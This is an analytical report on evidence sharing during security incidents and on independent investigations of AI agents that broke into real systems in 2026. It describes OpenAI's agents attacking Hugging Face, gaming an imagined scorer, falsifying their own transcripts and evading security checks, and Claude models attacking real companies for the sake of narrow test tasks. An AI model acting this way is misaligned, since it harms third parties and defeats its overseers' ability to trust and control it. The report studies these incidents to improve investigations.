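METR has published two near misses. In March 2026 someone stole a key to its account for public models and used about $600,000 of free credits from the developer over three weeks. In May, while attackers were probing its systems, METR exposed a tool for querying a database that was supposed to hold only non-sensitive evaluation data but had some output from sensitive models in it by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it. The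 May case shows that a careful classification scheme doesn't protect a file in the wrong database. METR deserves credit for publishing both incidents, which may make its record look worse than those of firms that stay silent.

A leak does more damage when the client has sent more than it needed to. Okta, which supplies login systems to other companies, often asked customers with technical problems for a recording of a browser session. These recordings can contain session tokens, which let anyone who holds them act as a logged-in user. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that an intruder had access to files associated with 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October 2023. The intruder used the tokens to take over sessions at five of them, according to *Okta customer support system breach impacted 134 customers* (Paganini, 2023). Forensic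 logs can contain the same kinds of token.

#### The responders who attacked companies

A dishonest employee of the outside firm doesn't need to break in to get the evidence. In November 2025, charges became public against American incident responders accused of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's systems or threaten to publish its data unless it pays. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* reports that Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for clients of DigitalMint. They and Angelo Martino, who also worked for DigitalMint, used the BlackCat gang's software to attack several US companies in 2023.

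One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. The three had agreed to give the gang 20%, which left roughly $320,000 each. They also caused the leak of patient data from a doctor's office, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and were each sentenced to four years on 30 April 2026.

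Martino also betrayed his own clients. From April 2023, BlackCat paid him for the confidential negotiating positions of five victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. The Hacker News (2026) adds that he passed on their insurance policy limits, so the gang knew how much each victim could pay. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was sentenced in July to 70 months in prison. The authorities have seized $10 million of his assets.

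Three criminals are too few to show how common such betrayal is, and the Justice Department doesn't accuse either employer of taking part in its announcements of the case. The case is more useful for judging safeguards. A confidentiality clause would not have stopped people who were already committing extortion. A rule that two employees must approve each disclosure would have failed if the two were Martino and Martin. Giving the negotiator less information would have worked better. Martino needed to know the client's next offer, but the client could have withheld its policy limit.

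#### Competitors, eavesdroppers and software

Few firms have the skills to investigate an AI developer, so one that does is likely to work for other developers too. METR works with several AI companies and keeps sensitive material behind information barriers, which restrict it to the staff on a particular project. These barriers protect files, but an investigator will still remember a developer's training method, so the developer may want named investigators who agree not to advise a competitor for a few months. That is a lot to ask of a small firm, and the developer may have to pay for the lost work.

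Intruders also read the response team's messages. Microsoft reported in 2022 that the extortion group Lapsus$ had joined victims' crisis calls and chat channels to learn how they were responding. When AI agents cause the incident, another model may find the evidence. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Responders should store preserved credentials and incident notes where no running agent can reach them.

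Investigators can also leak evidence to the supplier of a hosted AI tool. Hugging Face avoided this in July, although it had set out to use hosted models.

### Hugging Face's log analysis

A language model helped Hugging Face notice the July intrusion by sorting its security alerts and linking several that pointed to a compromise. Staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercially hosted frontier models, but the suppliers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and code.

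Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. Agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

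Hugging Face's later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. During its response, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. It matched those logs with its own records and used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the code that the agents had encrypted. It then sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups. At two minutes per group, a person could read them all in about five weeks, whereas reading each action separately at the same pace would take more than 14.

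On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It later concluded from the analysis that the only customer content the intruder had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests that OpenAI's agents were trying to pass. The intruder had also read some operational records of search queries.

Hugging Face has an interest in this story because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. Even the METR and Redwood researchers whom OpenAI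 invited to work in its offices ran into its cyber safeguards until OpenAI lifted them.

The confidentiality benefit is easier to accept because it depends on where the model ran, not on who made it. A model on an isolated machine cannot send the evidence to its developer, but it can still make mistakes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used OpenAI's models to read the agents' transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Someone has to check the important findings against the original logs, whichever model produced them.

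### Why suppliers refuse, and vetted access

The suppliers had a good reason to block Hugging Face's requests. Anthropic argues that legitimate security work differs from an attack in who is doing it and who authorised it. A supplier usually sees only the text, which can be identical in both cases. If suppliers relaxed their safeguards for anyone who claimed to be responding to an incident, attackers would make the same claim. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

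Suppliers were also under political pressure. Forlini reports that in June the US government used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, after hearing that someone had got around the cyber safeguards on one of them. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, argued instead that Hugging Face's trouble showed there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue.

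Sacks's argument is strongest for attackers who can easily get another model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets this out in a mathematical model. Each group finds an adequate substitute for a restricted model at a constant rate *λ* per year, so the chance that it has one after *t* years is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

Restriction gives attackers an advantage in access when they find substitutes at a higher rate (*λ*) than defenders do. The paper assumes, rather than measures, baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year. The paper finds that a lead for attackers doesn't by itself justify open release, because release also helps less capable attackers. In July the defender found a substitute during the same investigation, but a company with no machines able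 to run one would have been stuck for longer.

Vetted access addresses the problem more directly by checking who the user is. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), Diana Kelley of Noma Security complained that no frontier supplier offered responders a verified way around the safeguards. The same article reports that OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident, so some route existed, but Hugging Face did not have access when it needed it.

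In August, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which removes the system-level safeguards for approved defenders. Its listed uses include incident response. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations as conditions of access. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*) that Daybreak Blue closes the gap Hugging Face's responders had encountered.

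That is probably right for much forensic work, though the model itself may still refuse some requests. In OpenAI's test of advanced offensive tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% normally and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. A specialised model in a more restricted tier completed 95%. The tasks involved building attacks rather than explaining logs, so the results don't show how often Daybreak Blue would fail to help an investigator.

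Anthropic's scheme has a tier for incident response and malware analysis, with a two-day target for decisions. A security firm that wants to use it for clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A firm with neither approval would therefore wait about nine days, while Hugging Face needed an answer in hours. Both the company and its retained firm should apply before an incident and test the access on material from an old attack.

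Approval still leaves a confidentiality problem, because Anthropic normally requires users in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Vetted models therefore suit material from which investigators have already removed passwords and other secrets. A model on the company's own machines is better for the rest.

### What each control fails to stop

Replacing credentials before sharing a log makes any old ones left in it useless. Okta also recommends removing credentials and tokens from the file, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Doing both makes sense because a search for secrets usually misses some. Neither measure helps against an intruder who can issue new credentials, as the agents on OpenAI's network could on 19 July. Responders then have to replace the signing key as well as the passwords.

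Having specialists work on company premises keeps the files in the building. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read unredacted transcripts there. But investigators still leave with whatever they remember, and the arrangement is slow if they have to travel or wait for a suitable machine. It also lets the company see which files interest them, which matters more when they are examining the company's own decisions than when they are looking for a thief.

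An organization can run queries for outside specialists instead of giving them a copy of the evidence. The Artifactory storage that OpenAI preserved held about 20 million entries. The outside researchers worked directly with the 1.2 million that followed the agents' naming convention for messages. An OpenAI employee helped them examine the other 18.8 million, and the researchers confirmed that those did not look like deliberate communication. With queries, specialists have to trust whoever runs them and can find only what they ask for. A long series of narrow queries can also reveal nearly as much as a copy.

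Staged release means handing over a little evidence at first and more when the early findings justify it. It limits the damage from an early leak but does not protect material already released. It also lets a company leave the most awkward evidence until last, when the investigators may have run out of time.

A separate chat service and phone list, on accounts that don't depend on the company's login system, prevent an intruder on the network from following the response. They don't help if a participant is dishonest or has a compromised phone. They probably fail more often because tired people go back to the usual chat, where everyone else is.

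Access logs record who opened each file. They may discourage a dishonest employee and can narrow down the source of a leak, but only if somebody reads them. METR missed the stolen key for weeks, partly because its staff were used to heavy usage and false errors, and partly because the credits were free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone.

If the outside firm deletes the evidence when the work ends, a later breach there exposes less. Deletion doesn't remove screenshots, forgotten backups or copies already stolen, and the client can rarely check that it happened. The contract's confidentiality clause still applies to whatever remains.

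### Personal data and trade secrets

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, which lets a company share personal data with security specialists, but only as much as the investigation needs. A company would struggle to justify handing over a month of customer conversations to investigate an incident that lasted one afternoon. European regulators also treat remote viewing from outside the European Economic Area as an international transfer, so the transfer rules apply when a specialist in New York views files stored on a server in Dublin.

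Replacing names with codes reduces the risk and may also change the recipient's legal position. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about coded comments that an EU body had sent to Deloitte, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. The sender still has to treat the data as personal. Codes work poorly for chatbot conversations, though, because someone who describes their job, illness and divorce may be identifiable without a name.

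A company can also lose trade-secret protection by sharing evidence without a confidentiality agreement. US federal law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and EU law requires "reasonable steps". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court wrote that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty of confidence loses the property right in it. A company should therefore have a specialist agree to confidentiality before showing them its weights or describing its training methods, even on a first call.

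How much control is reasonable depends on the circumstances. A court would probably expect tighter control over a frontier model's weights than over a customer list. An access log showing who saw what, when and under which terms would help the company prove its case, so it is useful even if nothing leaks.

### A staged sharing plan for a suspected theft of weights

As in the earlier example, suppose a company cuts a suspicious connection at 2:20 on a Saturday morning, after 150 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model have left. Under the plan below, the company shares more evidence at each stage only if it is needed to answer the next question.

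| Stage | Question | What the specialist receives | What the company holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call, Saturday 3:00 | What should we preserve, and what should we leave alone? | A spoken summary: a large outgoing transfer, its start and end, and the type of storage | The model's name, account names and all files |
| Saturday 4:00 | Where did the data go, and is anything else leaving? | Copies of network records and login histories, without passwords or tokens | The contents of files; customer data |
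| Saturday evening | How did the intruder get in, and are they still there? | Images of the affected machines, to examine on company computers | Weights, training data and unrelated machines |
| Monday | What exactly left, and can the thief use it? | The file's layout, its fingerprints and the log of who fetched its decryption key | The weights and the key |
| Wednesday or later | Did someone alter our copy, or is a file found elsewhere our model? | Full forensic access: two named specialists read the weights on an isolated company machine | Any means of copying the weights out |

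The company should copy the affected machines before it replaces their credentials, because the change may alert the intruder and overwrite evidence. It should then replace the credentials before the specialist opens the copies. If the intruder is still taking data, the company should stop that first.

Monday's work may make the last stage unnecessary. If the company stored the model in encrypted form, and the key log shows only normal use, the thief probably has 150 gigabytes of unreadable data. If the account that copied the file also fetched the key, the thief may be able to read part of the model, and the company has to find out which part. Even then, staff can often work that out from the file's layout without showing anyone the weights.

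Full access makes sense when the fingerprints don't match or a suspicious model turns up elsewhere. If the altered copy is serving customers, the company should not wait until Wednesday. The person who approves a jump to the last stage should justify the exception by writing down the question that the earlier evidence could not answer.

The number of people with access matters as much as the amount of evidence. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking something serious, independently of the others. With four people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%. With 40, it is about 18%. The 0.5% is invented, but the risk rises with each person added, which is why the last stage names two specialists rather than a whole firm.

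### When the investigator sees too little

The same plan can lead the specialist to a confident but wrong conclusion. If the specialist receives only Saturday's records, they will show that 150 gigabytes left, but not whether another account copied the whole model on Thursday. If one did, a report that the thief took 15% of the file would be wrong, and the company might decide not to warn anyone because of it.

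During the Okta breach, staff at 1Password, a maker of password software, rightly investigated suspicious activity but heard that there was no unauthorised access on Okta's side. They could not inspect Okta's systems, so they had to rely on this false assurance. They turned their attention to their own employee, who had uploaded a browser recording to Okta, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Two other customers, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, correctly insisted that Okta was the source.

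Okta then underestimated its own breach. It first said that 134 customers were affected, fewer than 1% of the total. About a month later it announced that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users, as Krebs on Security reported. Bradbury's *October Customer Support Security Incident* explains that Okta had reviewed the intruder's actions again and recreated the reports the intruder had run. An outside specialist with a copy of the logs but no access to the support system would have struggled to do that.

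Partial evidence also slowed the outside study of OpenAI's agents. After two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had said that assembling a fuller set would take substantial extra time, so haste can limit the evidence as much as secrecy can. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project between agents. They received many more transcripts on their third visit and learned that it was an agent's name, usually given to an agent that had assigned work to many others.

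They had suspected a gap after trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They could match only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face to a transcript in their set. They repeated the test on a new sample with the larger set of about 1,300 transcripts and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages.

Specialists can test whether the evidence they receive is complete. After a theft of model weights, for example, a specialist could take 50 random logins from the identity system and check whether each appears in the machine records the company supplied. If a third are missing, the specialist should ask for more records before estimating how much the thief took. The company can make this easier by supplying a full list of the evidence it holds, including items it has decided not to share.

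## Independent investigators of a model's behaviour

An incident response firm can establish which server an agent entered, when, and with whose password, but those facts don't explain why it did so. An agent that mistook a real company for part of an exercise can leave the same log entries as one that knew the company was off limits. A clearer description of the exercise might prevent the mistake, but a model that knowingly crosses boundaries needs retraining or closer monitoring, and its developer may have to withdraw it.

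Motive matters more when the intruder is a company's own model than when it is a person. Thousands of other copies of the model may be running elsewhere in the business, and the company has to find out whether they would do the same thing. When a person breaks in, the repairs are much the same whoever it was.

### The evidence an investigator needs

The reasons a model writes down in its transcripts and chains of thought may be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic acknowledged this in September 2026, when it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It had first explained the incidents largely by what the models wrote about their surroundings, but in the assessment it withdrew part of that explanation.

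An investigator can test a model's stated reasons by running it again. In a method called resampling, researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, change some of the evidence it sees and record whether its actions change. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company during a test. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which the original transcript alone could not have shown.

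Repeated runs also show how typical the behaviour was, and can reveal differences between models that a single run of each would not. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30%.

Staff can explain how the company trained the model and how the transcripts were chosen. A researcher at OpenAI noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why so many of them accepted work from agents they had never encountered, but the investigators had no mandate to follow it up.

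A company that rents a hosted model usually depends on the supplier for the full chain of thought and for access to anyone who knows how the model was trained.

### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study its agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined them under contract to METR.

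The agreement set seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents were attempting, had contributed to the misbehaviour. The day before, METR had published its own proposal for investigations of this kind. Wijk and colleagues list three topics from it that the agreement left out: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Without answers on those topics, it is hard to predict whether something similar will happen again.

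The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did on OpenAI's network but not judge how well OpenAI had responded.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, so the investigators had detailed evidence for only seven of the 18 days. The 26 June to 13 July period left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July.

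OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They started with about 80 transcripts, asked for more and received about 200 others. They received the full set of message-board entries late on the last planned day. They told OpenAI they could not draw confident conclusions, and it invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. Over the six days they interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and on the third visit they received the fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts.

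The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have omitted one of its most important findings.

The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Securing a dangerous model this way is sensible, but it also ruled out resampling. The investigators could not test, for example, whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if their assigned tasks had been solvable. A company could keep resampling possible by storing one copy on an isolated machine, for supervised experiments only.

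OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work. They opened the public report with a statement on whether the redactions had removed anything important. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others.

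### What the investigators found

Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

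The agents' reasons were stranger than a report on the break-in would have suggested. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be beaten in the way the task demands. Many of the agents were given one of these and looked for ways to cheat instead. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. The investigators understand that OpenAI never used such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

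Much of what followed was an attempt to deceive a scorer that did not exist. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. An incident response firm that saw only the stolen datasets would reasonably have classified the attack as data theft. The behavioural finding instead suggests removing impossible tasks from tests or giving agents an accepted way to report them.

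At least 96 transcripts contained falsified results from some of the agents' actions. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique. The agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none did.

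Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Some made small changes for ethical reasons, and one vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a dataset under false pretences. These objections rarely stopped anything. One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The evidence for these findings is unusually good for 7 to 13 July. The investigators estimated from their message-tracing test that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board. The evidence for earlier dates is thinner because they saw only one transcript from before OpenAI cleared the board on 6 July.

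The records may also be unreliable, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete entries. The investigators thought it unlikely that any agent had materially altered the board, but they could not rule it out.

### Using one model to investigate another

Most of the transcripts contained many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. At that rate, one person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of only a million tokens each.

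The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. They spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, and OpenAI raised their processing limit tenfold between the first visit and the third. The model's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran 12 searches for particular kinds of behaviour across all the transcripts, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of them.

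Besides making the errors described earlier, the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

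GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied or slanted its analysis, though they noticed no specific case. This is the most serious technical weakness in their report. It casts more doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people than on the number of messages, which a simple program can count.

Investigators could reduce the risk by having another developer's open-weight model, run on the company's own machines, analyse a random sample of transcripts. They could then closely read the passages where the two models' analyses disagree. This would not catch errors that both models make, so people would still need to read some transcripts in full, rather than only passages chosen by an AI.

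### Was the investigation independent?

Critics of the arrangement argued that the team was too small, that its questions were too narrow, and that OpenAI had too much control over publication. They also pointed out that any future invitation depends on OpenAI's goodwill. In their view, OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation without accepting the scrutiny that usually comes with one.

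The criticism of the scope is well founded. Somebody needed to examine the decision to let a run continue on 27 June and the compromise of OpenAI's own network in mid-July, but this team was not allowed to. Later work filled a small part of the gap by testing OpenAI's safeguards, though it did not examine the decisions people had made in June and July. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and reported several new vulnerabilities in October.

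Money is a less convincing objection to METR's independence. METR took no fee from OpenAI. It relies on donations, does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies, and says it has never taken funding from the companies themselves. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The $400,000 in credits is less than 1% of that, and the investigators used the credits to analyse OpenAI's incident.

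METR depends on AI companies for access. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had been conscious that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in". This concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they said they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The investigators deserve credit for this admission, but it exposes a problem that a redaction statement cannot solve. OpenAI commented on successive drafts, and in response the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone as well as correcting errors. Readers can see which passages are marked as redacted, but they can't tell whether the investigators softened a blunt sentence because they hoped companies would invite them back.

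METR had made a similar admission earlier in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with several AI companies. It wrote that its need for good relationships had influenced the design of the process and had given it a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it had refrained from making an unflattering claim. It also let companies remove some interesting supporting details without mentioning this in the redaction statement. A clean statement therefore means that the conclusions survived, but the company may still have removed details of interest.

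The defence of the arrangement is that the realistic alternative was no outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues called the work an "excellent precedent" and thanked OpenAI for the transcripts and its staff's time. OpenAI twice extended an investigation it could have ended after two days, and it supplied the data that exposed gaps in its earlier selection. Most of what critics know about the investigation's limits comes from the report itself.

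That defence justifies accepting the terms in an emergency, when evidence may disappear and nobody has offered better ones, but it is a weaker argument for using the same terms next time. The precedent also shows other companies how little they can offer and still be praised for openness.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. Anthropic found three incidents the next day and began telling the affected organisations on 27 July, three days before it disclosed the incidents publicly.

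The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from a simulated target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment had been left connected. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

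Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had investigated anything. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January, after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts in its July search, and the agents had missed a whole set of runs with internet access.

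Anthropic then widened the search from the 141,006 runs it had reviewed in July to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. Finding all the known cases is reassuring, though it is weaker evidence about forms of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

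#### How the explanation changed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that its models had been told they were in a simulation, so they arguably had reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The company contrasted this with OpenAI's incident, in which the models had broken out of a closed environment.

By 31 August the account had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

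The September assessment went further, mainly because of experiments on Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. If this belief had driven its actions, stronger evidence of a real setting should have made it more cautious. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were also much more likely to recognise a real system.

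The internal research model's behaviour also looked worse than it had in July. Anthropic had cited the fact that the model stopped its attack as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic deserves credit for publicly correcting itself before any outsider had reported. Its first explanation was more comfortable for a company that sells the models, and it relied too heavily on the models' own words. AI monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

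The assessment still leaves work for an independent investigator. Anthropic found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning, and it has not studied the fourth incident in the same depth. It also concluded that none of the models tried to conceal evidence. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check at least part of its analysis.

### Irregular's role

All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It wrote that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or by reading the logs more thoroughly.

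Irregular also worked with Anthropic on the July review while conducting its own investigation. Anthropic needed its help because only Irregular could explain how it had built and configured the environment. But both companies had an interest in how the review divided the blame, so neither could provide an independent judgement.

Air accident investigators face the same difficulty with aircraft manufacturers. The US National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers help gather facts but keeps them out of its analysis of the cause. A company could likewise have a testing firm supply records and answer technical questions while someone else decides what went wrong.

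An investigation limited to one developer also cannot show how far a supplier's mistake has spread. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that OpenAI and Meta confirmed their models had also reached real systems in tests involving Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular called the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were no current open issues. When asked whether other clients had been affected, the firm declined to give further details while its investigation continued.

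Client confidentiality may explain why Irregular hasn't said how many tests were affected, but its other customers still need to know. An independent investigator with access to Irregular's records for all its clients could establish the number without naming anyone. Developers could require this in their contracts with testing firms.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and verify the block before each evaluation. It also asked them to confirm that each task can be solved, give the model explicit boundaries, and monitor runs as they happen. Better isolation would not cover every case, such as a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions against real people and projects.

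### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate all four incidents. On paper the terms are much broader than those OpenAI offered in July.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Subject | Agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face | Four break-ins by Claude models |
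| Transcripts | About 1,300, almost all from 7 to 13 July | Wide access, including transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents |
| Running the models | Not possible for the main model | Planned in July for the relevant models |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 in free credits | METR's standard policy is to take no fee |
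| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Unclear for this investigation |
| Report | Published on 26 August | Apparently not published by late November |

Access to transcripts from other dates would let METR look for a wider pattern, which the OpenAI agreement ruled out. Being able to run the models would let it repeat Anthropic's experiments and try others. Eight weeks would also give people more time to read transcripts themselves.

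If the work started when Anthropic announced it, the eight weeks ended in November. METR's list of updates on 23 November included no report on the incidents, but it also omitted the August report on OpenAI, so the omission is only weak evidence that there was no report. But a week earlier, METR's home page featured the OpenAI investigation and had nothing on Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic had said it would give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, so the investigators may just be taking longer.

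### Access without free publication

METR's other work at Anthropic shows how much the right to publish matters. In October, METR released *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered part of the company's August report and disclosed that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers had seen relatively little, since they worked only from an internal version of the Risk Report.

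Anthropic already had a broader arrangement with METR under way. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

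The first results appeared on 5 November in the heavily redacted assessment of AI-accelerated research that later prompted a request from a British parliamentary committee. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

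Anthropic removed nothing from the review, although it could have vetoed it. It removed a great deal from the later assessment, which it could not veto, most likely because those evaluators had seen far more that was worth hiding. Wider access makes an evaluator's judgement better informed, but it can also mean that readers see less of the evidence behind that judgement.

The wider access let the public learn of a disagreement that a company with a veto could have kept quiet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

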